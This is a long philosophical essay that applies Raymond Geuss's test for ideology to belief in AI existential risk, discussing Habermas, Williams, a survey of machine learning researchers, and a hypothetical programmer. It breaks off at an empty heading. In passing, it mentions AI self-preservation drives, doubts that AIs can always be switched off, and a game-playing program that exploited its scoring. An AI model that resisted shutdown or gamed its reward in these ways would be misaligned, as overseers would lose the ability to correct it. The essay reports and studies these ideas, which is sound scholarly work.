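# Would AI risk believers keep their view if they knew where it came from? Raymond Geuss's test for ideology

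## What the test says and where it comes from

AI risk belief is the view that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People who hold it often add claims about how likely this is, how much it should matter compared with other problems, and what governments should do. A recurring criticism focuses more on the view's origins than on its claims. Critics trace it to a few wealthy donors and to a narrow milieu, meaning the social circle, institutions and reading through which a person acquires a belief. Believers answer that origins don't settle whether a belief is true, since a rich man can pay to spread a true idea. In logic, they are right. They accuse their critics of the genetic fallacy, which is inferring that a belief is false because its origin is bad.

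The critics may have a better argument, though. In *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), the philosopher Raymond Geuss described a way to fault a belief for its origin without first showing that it is false. The test is whether the people who hold the belief would give it up if they learned how they came to hold it. If they would, they can keep it only while they don't know its origin, which is a defect even if the belief is true.

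Geuss's book is a study of the Frankfurt School, the group of German social theorists that included Theodor Adorno, Herbert Marcuse and, a generation later, Jürgen Habermas. Much of it reconstructs what Habermas must have meant. In the pages most relevant here, Geuss works through the meanings of the word "ideology". *Ideology* (Eagleton 1994) reprints pages 4 to 22 of the book, with the passage on tainted origins on pages 272 to 274.

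### Three senses of one word

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ideology* (2025), most scholars credit the word "ideology" to Antoine Destutt de Tracy, a French philosopher of the revolutionary period, who used it to name a science of ideas. He hoped this science would cure people of a "false and blind consciousness". By 1893 the word had come to mean the kind of thinking he wanted to cure. In a letter from that year, which Geuss cites in a footnote, Friedrich Engels described ideology as thinking that a person does consciously but with a false consciousness, because the motives that really drive him remain unknown to him. This description already contains the basic idea of Geuss's test.

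Geuss distinguishes three senses of "ideology". In the descriptive sense, which belongs to anthropology, a group's ideology includes its members' beliefs, concepts, attitudes, values, rituals and even gestures, and every human group has one. Geuss also allows narrower versions, such as ideology as a world-view, meaning a set of beliefs that many members share, that fit together, that people do not easily give up, that shape conduct, and that deal with central matters like death or the need to work. Calling something an ideology in any of these ways implies no blame. AI safety researchers and their critics both have an ideology in the broad descriptive sense.

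In the pejorative sense, an ideology is a widely shared set of beliefs and attitudes that is defective in some way its holders do not see. Geuss ties this sense to a programme of criticism that starts from the observation that people are deluded about themselves, their position, their society or their interests, and aims to free them from the delusion. He calls the thing under criticism a "form of consciousness", a deliberately broad term. The political philosopher Michael Rosen, who is highly critical of the theory of ideology, uses "consciousness" for everything from basic attitudes to well-articulated theories. Understanding Society's *Critical theory in the Frankfurt School* quotes a passage from page 26 of Geuss's book in which he attributes to the School the view that a critic of ideology does not moralise but objects that people are deluded, however decent or nasty their outlook may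 be. From here on, "ideology" has the pejorative sense unless qualified.

The positive sense of "ideology" has been used less. Gilabert, in *Real Interests, Well-Being, and Ideology Critique*, describes it as the ideas of people who seek to change a bad social order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry disputes that this sense exists. It argues that once there were many ideologies rather than one science, anyone who praised an ideology was using the word descriptively and had separate moral or political grounds for the praise. The test does not depend on how this dispute is settled.

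### Three kinds of defect

A set of beliefs that is ideological in the pejorative sense must have something wrong with it. Geuss looks for the fault in the beliefs' standing as knowledge, in what they do for a social order, and in how people came to have them.

Geuss lists four kinds of epistemic defect. People may mistake the kind of claim they are making, as when they present a value judgement as a statement of fact. They may mistake something that human beings do, and could stop doing, for a natural process. They may mistake the interest of one group for the interest of everybody. Or they may treat a self-fulfilling belief as an independent observation. For example, a society that thinks the members of some group are lazy, and treats them accordingly, may make them lazy and then cite their laziness to justify the treatment.

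A belief has a functional defect when the fault lies in its effects. The usual example is a legitimating belief, one that makes a power or institution seem justified to those who accept it. Geuss distinguishes justifying a power from merely supporting it. People who think the ruling class is too strong and ruthless to resist will not rebel, so their belief supports its rule, but nobody would offer its ruthlessness as a justification for that rule. He also points out that showing that a belief supports unequal power establishes little on its own, since some unequal power may be legitimate or, at a given stage of history, unavoidable.

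Beliefs can also serve power without being a delusion. In his October 1982 review of the book for The New York Review of Books, the historian Quentin Skinner offers the British monarchy as a possible case of beliefs that uphold an unjust arrangement by drawing attention away from the injustice, even though none of them is false. For Geuss, beliefs with bad effects count as a delusion only if someone who held them would give them up on learning of those effects. He applies this condition here to the function of beliefs, and he uses the same one when he turns to their origins.

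To give a genetic critique of a belief is to criticise it for its origin, its history or the motives for adopting it. Geuss collects several examples. W. G. Runciman read the later Engels as saying that beliefs are ideological because the believer's social situation, and thereby his interests, caused them. Karl Mannheim, a founder of the sociology of knowledge, held that beliefs are ideological because they express the experience of a class. The Frankfurt School's fondness for psychoanalysis suggested that ideologies might be collective rationalisations.

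Many arguments that look like genetic critiques actually allege an epistemic error and use the belief's origin as evidence of it. Suppose a critic says that a belief arose among factory owners and therefore presents their interest as everyone's. Geuss, whom Skinner quotes, calls such an origin "at best a more or less reliable indicator" of the error, so the critic still has to find the error in the belief. Many complaints about the funding of AI risk research have the same form. If the complaint is that donors with a stake in AI tend to pay for exaggerated forecasts, the funding is a clue, and the next step is to check the forecasts.

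Later writers draw the boundaries somewhat differently. Buchanan and Levinson (2025), in *Theories of Ideology*, count a flawed process of forming and spreading beliefs as an epistemic defect, whereas Geuss's list of epistemic defects concerns what the beliefs are and what supports them. They also describe genetic critique as the claim that knowing how an ideology arose and spread gives us "conclusive reasons" to reject it, which is much stronger than anything Geuss says in his own voice. Gilabert, by contrast, leaves origin out of the definition of ideology. He argues that a racist ranking of human groups counts as ideology whatever its history and, citing Geuss, that a bad history is not enough by itself to make a belief false or harmful.

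### How Geuss gets past the genetic fallacy

Geuss himself raises the obvious objection that a belief's history gives no one a reason to reject it. He allows that an unsavoury history may make us suspicious and lead us to examine the belief more carefully than usual, but suspicion is not a ground for rejection. He considers the reply that a belief can express the outlook of a single class and so address only that class's needs. Outsiders might then sensibly ignore it, but their reason would be that it does not fit their situation, which they could find out without knowing its history. The objection relies on the standard distinction between the context of discovery (how someone came upon a claim) and the context of justification (what supports it).

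Geuss accepts that it is a fallacy to reject a scientific statement because of where it came from. He writes that he has to show the same move is "not necessarily a fallacy for forms of consciousness". This matters for AI risk belief because part of that belief is a forecast about a technology, which looks a lot like a scientific statement. The attitudes and priorities that go with the forecast look more like the forms of consciousness Geuss had in mind.

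Geuss distinguishes motives that people *do* not acknowledge, which are common, from motives that they *could* not acknowledge. On the psychoanalytic model, ideologies are systems of belief that people accept for "reasons which they could not acknowledge". To show the difference, Geuss imagines someone who has cultivated a habit of virtuous action for entirely narcissistic reasons. On recognising this, the person loses only some of the drive to continue. They may stop or carry on, but the habit may still be the right one, and they can still see that it is. If the holders of an ideology had to recognise their motives, however, they would see that "there is no reason for them to accept it".

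Put in steps, and widened from motives to origins in general, the argument runs like this:

1. The members of a group hold a belief and do not know what led them to it.
2. If they learned what led them to it, they would find, by standards they already accept, that they had no reason left to hold it.
3. So they can go on holding it only as long as they remain ignorant of its origin.

None of the steps is about whether the belief is true. A critic who argues this way uses the belief's history to draw a conclusion about the people who hold it, not about the world, and so does not commit the genetic fallacy. The critic also judges the holders by their own standard, since step 2 depends on what they would count as a good or bad way of coming to believe something. Whether they then *ought* to give up the belief is a separate and disputed question.

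Step 2 also requires more than a change of mind. A belief fails the test only if its holders find that the revelation took away their reasons for it. Someone might instead drop a belief after an embarrassing revelation because her friends have started to laugh at it. Like the narcissist, she would then have less drive but the same reasons.

Geuss ends the passage with three doubts about whether his analysis succeeds, and each bears on AI risk. He wonders whether there are cases in which the *only* motive or reason for adopting an outlook is one that its holders cannot acknowledge. Believers in AI risk can usually produce arguments, so a critic would have to show that their belief does not depend on those arguments. Geuss also asks whether "cannot" means that the holders would refuse to look at the motive, or that they would look and then be unable to keep the outlook. Finally, he asks whether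 the analysis extends beyond motives to other parts of a belief's causal history. Foundation grants and circles of friends can shape a belief, but they are not motives. A person with honest motives may still have met only one side of a question because somebody paid for that side to be everywhere she looked. Geuss therefore leaves open, in this passage, whether the test applies to donors and social circles.

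Geuss found few clear examples. In *Ideal Speech*, a review for the London Review of Books, Geoffrey Hawthorn reports Nietzsche's attack on Christianity as perhaps a rare exception. Nietzsche claimed that the religion grew out of hatred, envy, resentment and weakness. That history is very much in doubt, but if it were correct, it would embarrass Christians in particular, because Christianity itself teaches them to reject these motives. Critics of AI risk belief could likewise appeal to believers' own standards, since many believers pride themselves on following evidence wherever it leads and would not like to learn that their belief came from something else.

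### What belongs to Habermas

The phrase "reflectively unacceptable" comes from Geuss's reconstruction of Habermas. A belief is reflectively unacceptable when its holders would give it up if they knew how they came to hold it.

Skinner's review explains the reasoning behind the test. Habermas is interested in legitimating beliefs, above all those that lead people to accept repressive institutions as rightful or necessary. He thinks people could rationally acquire such beliefs only in free and unlimited debate among equals, which he calls the "ideal speech situation". But people did not acquire them that way. For instance, nobody held a free debate on whether to have the economic system we live under. If we saw this clearly, we would recognise that we keep these beliefs only because we wrongly suppose that we acquired them "in a rational and appropriate way".

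On Skinner's reading, people with "false consciousness" are wrong about how they acquired a belief, and as a result wrong about whether it is suitable for them to hold. The belief itself may be true or false. The passage in Eagleton's reprint is mainly about motives, but Skinner's version also covers how people acquired a belief, so it is closer to critics' complaints that donors and milieu influenced how people came to believe in AI risk.

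Habermas makes a stricter claim, according to Geuss's summary, quoted in a reader's review on LibraryThing. He holds that if an outlook is reflectively unacceptable, people could have come to hold it only through coercion. According to a passage Hawthorn quotes in the London Review of Books, Habermas believes he can prove that everyone would agree to reject any such outlook, using something like an argument from what all speakers must presuppose. He also believes that everyone is already tacitly committed to the same view of what counts as coercion.

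Geuss reports these claims without accepting them. He finds it hard to believe that pre-dynastic Egyptians or ninth-century French serfs held the idea that truth emerges from free discussion, and Skinner quotes him calling the proof "a transcendental deduction of a series of non-facts". One can keep the test without the proof. The question is then only what particular people, with the standards they actually have, would do with a particular piece of information.

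### A village and its water

Suppose the people in a village below a mine believe that their water is safe. Nearly all of them believe it because they read it in the local paper, and they do not know that the mining company owns the paper. One woman believes it because she tested the water herself and found nothing wrong with it.

Now somebody tells the village who owns the paper. This is disclosure, which means telling believers facts about the origin of their belief. The villagers who relied on the paper already think that one should not take a company's word about its own waste, and they apply this rule to other companies all the time. When they apply it here, they find they have no other reason for their belief, and they drop it. The woman who tested the water keeps her belief because, although she may have read the same articles, she never relied on them.

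So the same belief is reflectively unacceptable for most of the village but acceptable for one resident. A verdict from the test applies to people who hold a belief for certain reasons, and a critic who gives a single verdict for everybody has not checked whether their reasons differ. The verdict also doesn't settle whether the water is clean. It may well be, and the woman's result suggests so. A villager who concludes that the water is poisoned because the mine owns the paper has committed the genetic fallacy. He has learned only that he did not know whether the water was clean. He could ask to see the woman's results, and if they satisfied him, he would again believe that the water is clean, this time for a reason he could examine without giving up the belief.

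The villagers' belief could also have either of the other two kinds of defect, and each would call for different evidence. An epistemic defect might be that "safe" was the editor's judgement about how much lead a village should put up with, printed as though it were a measurement. To find a functional defect, one would ask how the belief helps the mine, which presumably faces fewer lawsuits because of it, and whether the villagers would keep the belief once they saw this. Neither inquiry requires knowing who owns the newspaper.

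Small changes to the story can change the result. Suppose a miner believes that the water is safe because he cannot bear to think that his wages come from poisoning his children. Geuss started from this kind of motive, and news about the paper's owner would not affect it. Or suppose some villagers hear the news and say that they do not care who owns a newspaper. If that is really their standard, they keep the belief and pass. Because the test relies on people's own standards, those with lax standards pass easily.

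The answer is different again under Habermas's stricter claim, which concerns beliefs that people *could* only have acquired under coercion. He uses "coercion" broadly enough to cover the absence of free debate, so secret control of the village's only newspaper might count. But the woman reached the belief by free inquiry, so it does not meet the strict wording, even though most of her neighbours would drop it tomorrow. A critic who applied that wording to AI risk belief would have to show that nobody could arrive at the view by thinking freely about the evidence, and a single believer who had done so would refute the claim. Under Geuss's looser question, the critic would be making a claim about actual believers, and would have to find out what they relied on and what they would do if they learned where their view came from.

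## Choosing which belief and which believers to test

To find out what actual believers would do, a critic first has to say what would count as failing the test. Let p be a belief, and let O be some fact about its origin, such as a donor's grant or a circle of friends. A person's belief in p fails with respect to O if all four of these conditions hold:

1. O helped to cause the person's belief in p, or sustains it now.
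2. The person is unaware of this.
3. On learning it, the person would give up p.
4. The learning itself would be the reason for giving up p, rather than some other change that came along with it.

What causes a belief can differ from what sustains it. A student might first hear about AI risk at a dinner that a foundation paid for, and believe in it ten years later because of experiments she has run herself. The dinner caused her belief, but learning who paid for it would not undermine her current reasons. Another person might reach the same view alone but keep it only because all his friends share it.

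It is hard to judge whether believers already know where their belief came from. A researcher on a grant knows who pays her, and probably thanks the funder in her papers, but she may not know whether the money affected what she believes. To tell her something new, a critic would need evidence of that influence, which is much harder to get than a list of grants.

The condition about reasons matters when a disclosure contains evidence about AI. Suppose a researcher learns that her funder shelved a study that found the danger smaller than expected. If she changes her mind, it may be because of the study's findings, and she might have reacted the same way had she found the study in a library.

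### The claims inside AI risk belief

People who say that they believe in AI risk may mean several things, and one person can have good reasons for some of them and none for others. At least four claims need separate tests:

- (a) Advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.
- (b) The probability of this exceeds a stated figure, such as 10%.
- (c) The risk deserves priority over the harms that AI is doing already.
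- (d) Companies that care about safety should therefore build the technology first.

Claim (b) needs the figure because estimates vary widely. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Field also cites a large survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which roughly 40% of machine learning authors gave catastrophic outcomes a chance of more than 10%. If someone lowers her estimate from 15% to 8% on learning where it came from, she has given up (b) at the 10% mark but still holds (a).

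Claim (c) adds a value judgement. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, describe two stereotyped camps, one worried about AI that nobody can control and the other about discrimination and similar present harms. They attribute much of the disagreement between the camps to different views of how likely uncontrollable AI is. But they also describe a difference in values that would remain if everyone agreed on the odds. Research in the first camp mostly expresses the utilitarian aim of protecting as many people as possible, including future generations, while the second camp gives more weight to people who are already the most burdened. Bristow and co-authors think that researchers' backgrounds and relative privilege may explain some of this difference. If so, (c) is a natural target for a genetic critique.

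Claim (d) is a strategy, and it assumes that somebody else is about to build the technology anyway and that a careful company would stay careful while racing. Neither assumption follows from the other claims, so a person could accept (a), (b) and (c) and still conclude that nobody should build it.

### Does the test apply to a forecast?

Claim (a) concerns what certain machines could do, so it does not look like the legitimating beliefs for which Habermas designed the test.

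Some evidence suggests that people argue about (a) and (b) as they would about other factual matters. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to extract the arguments that guests on the Lex Fridman podcast gave for their conclusions about AI. They sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. On existential risk, they compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones and found that the disagreements came mainly from forecasts and causal claims. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they differ over how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure.

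The test can still apply to (a), because good reasons can exist for a factual belief without being a particular person's reasons for holding it. In an essay in Eagleton's collection, the social theorist Jon Elster asks why Malthus believed that economic growth required unproductive consumption. According to Keynes, good economic reasons led Malthus to the belief, while according to Marx, he wanted to justify the existence of the unproductive classes, to which he belonged. Elster argues that the existence of good reasons does not settle which account is right, so one has to look at how Malthus came to hold the belief.

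Koçak and colleagues analysed the reasoning that podcast guests expressed, and they also warn that it need not match the reasoning that produced the guests' opinions. In 76% of cases, the language models had to infer at least one premise of the argument that the speaker never stated.

So (a) can fail the test for a particular person, just as "the water is safe" failed for most of the villagers. A villager who stops trusting the newspaper can send a sample to a laboratory, but someone who stops trusting her sources on (a) can only go back to the arguments, look at how present systems behave, and judge how much that behavior shows about systems that don't exist yet. Many people would find this hard to do without trusting someone else again.

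If (a) failed the test, that would also matter less politically than Habermas's cases do, because (a) does not justify anyone's power by itself. It supports a policy only when combined with other beliefs, and depending on those beliefs, it can support a ban on the technology or a head start for one company.

### Williams's test and the case for building first

Claim (d) does justify a power. If it is true, certain companies may, and even should, build something that they themselves say could end in catastrophe. Most of the people who would bear the consequences have no say in the decision.

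The philosopher Bernard Williams developed a version of the test for claims that justify power, which he calls the critical theory principle in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005). Under this principle, accepting a justification "does not count if the acceptance itself is produced by the coercive power" that the justification is meant to support. *What Can Epistemic Normativity Tell Us About Politics?* (Rossi, 2025) gives a toy example in which people in a patriarchal society believe that father knows best because their fathers taught them so. Williams thought the principle sound but admitted that it is difficult to decide what "produced by" means.

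The 2005 essay is about the legitimacy of states. Aytac (2022) points out in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* that the idea seems to have a much broader scope in Williams's earlier book, *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). There Williams starts from a rule about any society in which one party has more power than another. If the weaker party accepts a story that justifies the arrangement, and the basic cause is the stronger party's power, that acceptance does not make the arrangement legitimate.

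This simple version of the rule would condemn too much. Children learn geography because the law sends them to school, but nobody doubts geography for that reason. Reasoning with people also can't be cleanly separated from having power over them. Richard Rorty's review of the book in the London Review of Books quotes Williams's concession that persuasion "is still a species of power". Williams therefore turns to almost the same question as Geuss's, which he calls the critical theory test. The test requires more than present agreement because, as Newey observes in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, a regime's power may itself be what makes people ready to accept it.

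Williams then imagines how a group might come to give up such a belief:

1. They believe that the system they live under is basically just.
2. They notice that they believe this only because members of the more powerful party taught them to.
3. They see that these teachers have the authority to say so only if the system *is* just.
4. They see that the teachers would sincerely believe in their own authority, and teach the same thing, even if it were false.

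At that point they have no reason left to accept what they were taught. A pupil who applies the same steps to geography does not reach that conclusion, because a teacher has no obvious reason to make up rivers, and the lessons show roughly how a person could find out about rivers without a teacher.

The steps hold fairly easily for (d). Suppose a woman believes it because people at AI companies explained it to her. They seem qualified to say who should build the technology largely because they are building it, but whether they should be building it is the question at issue. They also have a motive to believe (d) even if it is false, since it implies that they have a duty to do what they already want to do.

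The steps work less well for (a). Companies may benefit when the public worries about extinction, though Bristow and colleagues list this as a point that people in the field dispute. So a company might promote (a) out of self-interest. But nobody's qualifications to discuss (a) depend on it being true, and people with no stake in any company can examine the arguments.

Even (d) is not a perfect fit. AI companies do not coerce anyone into accepting it in Aytac's narrow sense, which covers violence, credible threats and other ways of giving refusal consequences too severe to accept. The broader test of 2002 therefore suits (d) better than the principle of 2005. Williams was also thinking of a weaker party that accepts a stronger party's story. This describes a member of the public who accepts (d), but a founder who accepts it belongs to the stronger party. If the founder believed it before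 the company existed, as may be the case, the company's power cannot have caused the belief, though the company's success may sustain it now. Geuss's original question about motives that people could not acknowledge is more useful for founders.

### Who the believers are

The same disclosure will mean different things to different believers. Researchers who live on grants for AI risk work already know who funds them, so a critic would have to show them an influence they had missed. Staff and founders of AI companies have salaries and shares that depend on the technology being built, which matters most for (d). Academics whom the donors do not fund may have had no contact with them. If their reasons for holding (a) do not come from work the donors paid for, facts about the donors cannot make their belief fail the test. Members of the public mostly have to take the matter on trust and may never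 have heard of the donors, so they could more easily be unaware of an origin that matters to them.

Field's survey covers some of these people. He emailed about 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of them authors of papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 responded. Field asked how far they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five of the statements bear most closely on (a) and (b):

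| Statement | Share of all respondents who agree | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
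| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

The three groups give similar answers about self-preservation, which is one of the usual premises for (a), but differ widely on whether people overstate the risks, which is closer to (b). Since 77% think researchers should be concerned and 43% think the risks are overstated, at least a fifth of respondents must think both, assuming the same people answered both questions. Those people accept something like (a) but reject (b) at the figure they think the worriers have in mind. A critic who asked them only whether they "believe in AI risk" would not learn which of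 the two claims they accept.

The numbers for safety researchers call for caution because they seem to come from only about seven people. Field classes 9.3% of respondents as safety researchers, and every mean for this group is a whole number of sevenths. Most of the group came from one programme, the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, which also paid for the survey. About nine in ten of the people Field emailed did not respond, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more willing to. Field also warns that progress in AI can quickly make such surveys out of date.

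The survey is also much better evidence of what these people believe than of why they believe it. Field did find that people who knew the vocabulary of AI safety worried more. One term he asked about was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as keeping themselves running. Only 21% of respondents said they knew the idea well or fairly well. People more familiar with it tended to agree less that the risks are overstated, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). Among those who knew about "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

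Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be right, but people who are already worried may be more likely to read the research, or the circles that teach the vocabulary may also teach the worry. Critics would favour the last explanation, but Field's data cannot show which of the three is correct.

Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts to read and then presented the statements again. Three of the texts warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. He found no statistically significant difference in their effects. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text, which is too few to detect anything but a large effect. None of the texts told respondents where their own beliefs came from, so the study did not test whether learning this would change their views.

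The survey provides little evidence about (c) and (d). One respondent rejected (c), writing that the pressing danger is "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" rather than AI that destroys humanity, but Field did not ask everyone to compare the two. He asked when we should build AGI, and the safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon". That answer is hard to reconcile with a race to build it first, so the people most convinced of the danger may not be the ones who hold (d). The industry group seems to have had about 14 members, whom Field describes as engineers and researchers. Their answers cannot show what the founders of leading AI companies believe, and he did not survey the public.

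### One person, four results

Suppose a programmer called Ruth believes all four claims. She studied machine learning, spent a summer on a free fellowship about AI risk, and then took a job at a company that says it puts safety first. She now learns several facts about how she came to believe them.

She came to believe (a) as a student, when she trained a program to play a game and it learned to exploit a fault in the scoring instead of playing. She worked out for herself why a much more capable system might do something similar with worse consequences. The fellowship gave her names for ideas she already had. She does not hold them because of the fellowship, so learning who paid for it does not change her belief in (a).

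For (b), Ruth says that the chance of catastrophe is above 20%. She based this on an anonymous poll at the fellowship, where the median answer was 25%, and she thought of the participants as independent judges. She then learns that the organisers chose applicants partly for how worried they already were. She would throw out a poll like that on any other subject, so she gives up her figure, and the belief that the chance is above 20% fails the test. The belief that it is above 1% passes, because her own reasoning still convinces her of it.

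Her belief in (c) did come from the fellowship. The reading list had a lot about future generations and almost nothing about people denied welfare payments because of faulty software. Ruth had not noticed this, and she is annoyed. She reads what the list left out, thinks about it for a month, and still concludes that preventing extinction should come first. So (c) passes the test, because she keeps the belief after learning how the fellowship influenced it.

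She thought she had reasoned her way to (d) as well. Then she finds old messages, from a month before the company offered her a job, in which she argued that nobody should build the technology. Every argument that changed her mind came from a colleague with shares in the company, and when she looks for another reason to believe (d), she cannot find one. She would not accept a case for drilling that rested only on arguments from people with shares in an oil company. She gives up (d) for that reason, so it fails the test.

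## When a believer's own verdict counts

Ruth's results were easy to read because the story reported her thoughts. A critic who ran the test on a real programmer would have only her answer. She might say that she still believes (c) because she has given talks about it for six years and hates to back down in front of a critic, because her salary depends on it, or because she shares a house with four people who believe it. The opposite answer can be just as misleading. She might drop (d) because the disclosure embarrassed her, or because it came from a well-known professor who seemed very sure what it meant.

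A critic can do much less about such answers when they are sincere than when they are insincere. Bevir (1996), in *Ideology as Distorted Belief*, traces both deception and self-deception to a "rogue pro-attitude", his term for a preference, other than the one for true belief, that improperly affects what someone believes or says. Deceivers know what they believe and say something else. In one of Bevir's examples, a politician blames a depression on the world economy but privately thinks his government helped cause it. Self-deceivers hide the belief from themselves as well. Another of Bevir's politicians sincerely expects to win an election but avoids the campaign, prepares to move out of his official residence and plans his memoirs.

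An insincere researcher may tell the truth if nobody can trace the answer to her. Anonymity won't help with a self-deceived researcher, because she already says what she thinks she believes. Bevir concludes that self-deceivers cannot report the preference influencing them, so an observer has to infer it from what they do.

### Unlimited discussion, or the standards people already have

For Habermas, the verdict that counts is the one people would reach in the ideal speech situation, a free and unlimited debate among equals in which everyone affected by a decision can take part and people change their minds only because of better arguments. In his review for The New York Review of Books, Skinner compares the idea to the social contract. The test is whether people could have agreed to an institution under free and equal conditions, even if they never met to do so.

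This would demand a lot of an AI researcher. To reach a verdict on (d), Ruth would have to discuss it with people who have no shares in her company, people who want nobody to build the technology, and some of the billions who would bear the consequences. Nobody could hint that her answer might affect her job, and a product deadline could not cut the discussion short. Removing open threats would not be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Theory* gives the example of economic interests that block redistribution because everyone knows that investment might fall. Similarly, an AI company's staff will probably avoid asking whether the company should exist if they all know that the question annoys the people who decide promotions, even if nobody forbids it.

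Nobody has ever been in an ideal speech situation, so nobody can observe what people would conclude in one. Hawthorn complains in the London Review of Books that the criterion yields nothing definite for the here and now. Defenders accept that the situation is an ideal. The historian Martin Jay, in a reply to Geuss in The Point, treats it as a condition that real discussions can approach but never reach, and Habermas came to use it as a standard for judging actual agreements. That seems a sensible use, but it doesn't tell us what Ruth would conclude. If a critic claimed that she would drop (d) after unlimited discussion and a colleague claimed that she would keep it, neither could show that the other was wrong.

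Geuss also doubts that people would understand themselves even then. Public Seminar's *Why I Believe in Communicative Action* (2019) quotes a passage in which he borrows the philosopher W. V. Quine's idea that even when I talk to myself, I have to interpret the speaker from what he does, as I would a foreigner whose language I had never heard. If that is right, Ruth might still misunderstand why she believes (d) even if we removed every pressure on her. By 2019 Geuss thought Habermas's ideal both incoherent and ideological. Jay sees some bad faith in giving reasons against the power of reasoning, but admits that this doesn't refute Geuss's case.

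Geuss contrasts Habermas with Adorno, for whom criticism starts from the standards people already have at their time and place. On this view, Ruth has to judge (d) by the standards she applies to beliefs on other subjects, as she did when she thought of the oil company. A critic can partly check what those standards are by looking at her record. Perhaps she once reviewed a paper and objected that a drug's manufacturer had paid for the trial, or told a friend not to trust a landlord's survey of his own building. Bevir defends a similar view, that people are irrational when they break their own rules for forming beliefs. He argues that everyone has such rules, because nobody could decide what to believe without them.

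Adorno's answer is easier to apply, but its verdicts may hold only for people who share the same standards for judging beliefs. A researcher who learned to trust numerical estimates and long chains of argument may see nothing wrong with a belief she reached through them, while an engineer who expects test results might drop the same belief after learning its history. Worse, the same community may have given its members both the belief and the standards they use to judge it.

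The Frankfurt School ran into a version of this problem. Its members had criticised liberal societies for failing to live up to liberal values, but this method was no longer adequate against fascism, which did not share those values. Bevir accepts a similar limit when he allows that a sincere and consistent Nazi might hold beliefs that are not distorted in his sense, though we can still call them false. For AI risk belief, it would help to ask about standards people learned before they heard of AI risk, say in a physics laboratory or from a parent who was an auditor. These standards are local too, but they did not come from the AI risk milieu.

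In his later work, Geuss favours the local answer. In the Hannah Arendt Center's *Presuppositions*, his reply to Jay and the philosopher Seyla Benhabib, he denies that there are any special grounds outside all contexts, and says that what people can know at a given time is limited and changes. The contrast may be less stark than it looks, since Outhwaite (2020) argues that Habermas and the earlier Frankfurt theorists are closer on how to justify criticism than the philosopher Fabian Freyenhagen claims. In practice, a critic can use both approaches, asking believers for a verdict by their existing standards and using Habermas's conditions as a list of pressures to reduce beforehand. Unlimited discussion is impossible to arrange, but some pressures are easy to remove, such as the presence of a believer's employer.

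### What a patient's agreement proves

Critical theories, as Geuss describes them, aim to free people by showing them something about themselves. A central idea in his account is that people's own response can confirm a criticism of them. If such a theory can be true or false, he writes in a passage quoted by Understanding Society, "we would like to know under what conditions it would be falsified". He holds that its factual claims must agree with observation, as in any science, and that the people it describes must also freely assent to it. According to a New Blackfriars review of *The Idea of a Critical Theory*, he concludes that critical and scientific theories differ only in degree.

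People can freely accept a false account of where their belief came from. A group of former fellows, for example, might freely agree that a reading list gave them their belief in (c), even though records show that most of them held it before they applied. Timing is also a problem, because a critical theory addresses people who are not yet free, and their assent counts least when they first hear it.

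Habermas took his model from psychoanalysis. An analyst might suggest to a patient that his rage at his employer is really rage at his father. The patient resists, goes back over his memories, and finally recognises that this is true. Skinner describes how Habermas applies this to society: people become aware of what determined their beliefs, come to understand their situation correctly, and this understanding frees them. In *Knowledge and Human Interests*, Habermas held that an analyst's interpretation is valid only once the patient accepts it as knowledge about himself.

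In "Constructions in Analysis" (1937), Freud responded to the complaint that analysts play "heads I win, tails you lose" by counting a patient's yes as confirmation and his no as resistance. He argued that neither answer settles much by itself, and he gave more weight to what followed, such as new memories that fitted the interpretation.

The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum argued in *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984) that such responses are poor evidence too. Analysts give patients hints about what they expect to find, and patients may then produce memories to match. Freud's defence was that only an interpretation that matched something real in the patient would cure him. Grünbaum answered that patients also recover without treatment or under rival therapies, so a recovery doesn't show that the interpretation was correct. He also argued, against Habermas, that patients have no privileged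 view of what caused their symptoms. They have to infer the cause, as an onlooker would, and can get it wrong.

Grünbaum's objection also applies to AI risk belief. Suppose a critic spends an afternoon telling Ruth that the free summer made her believe (c), and she finally says that he is probably right. He has learned very little about what caused her belief. For that he needs evidence from outside their conversation, such as dated messages or an old application form. Ruth's response is better evidence of whether she would keep (c) once she accepted his account, because she only has to keep the belief or give it up, not work out what caused it. She may still be saying what he wants to hear, so someone else should ask her again when he isn't there.

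Skinner points out another difference between patients and citizens. A patient struggles with himself, whereas Habermas blames institutions, and an institution that harms some people may serve the real interests of others. Those who benefit can support it without being deluded. A founder might learn how he came to believe (d), see that the belief has made him rich, and keep it. Others may strongly object to what he does, but they can't say he believes (d) only because he doesn't know where the belief came from.

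### Believers who do not change their minds

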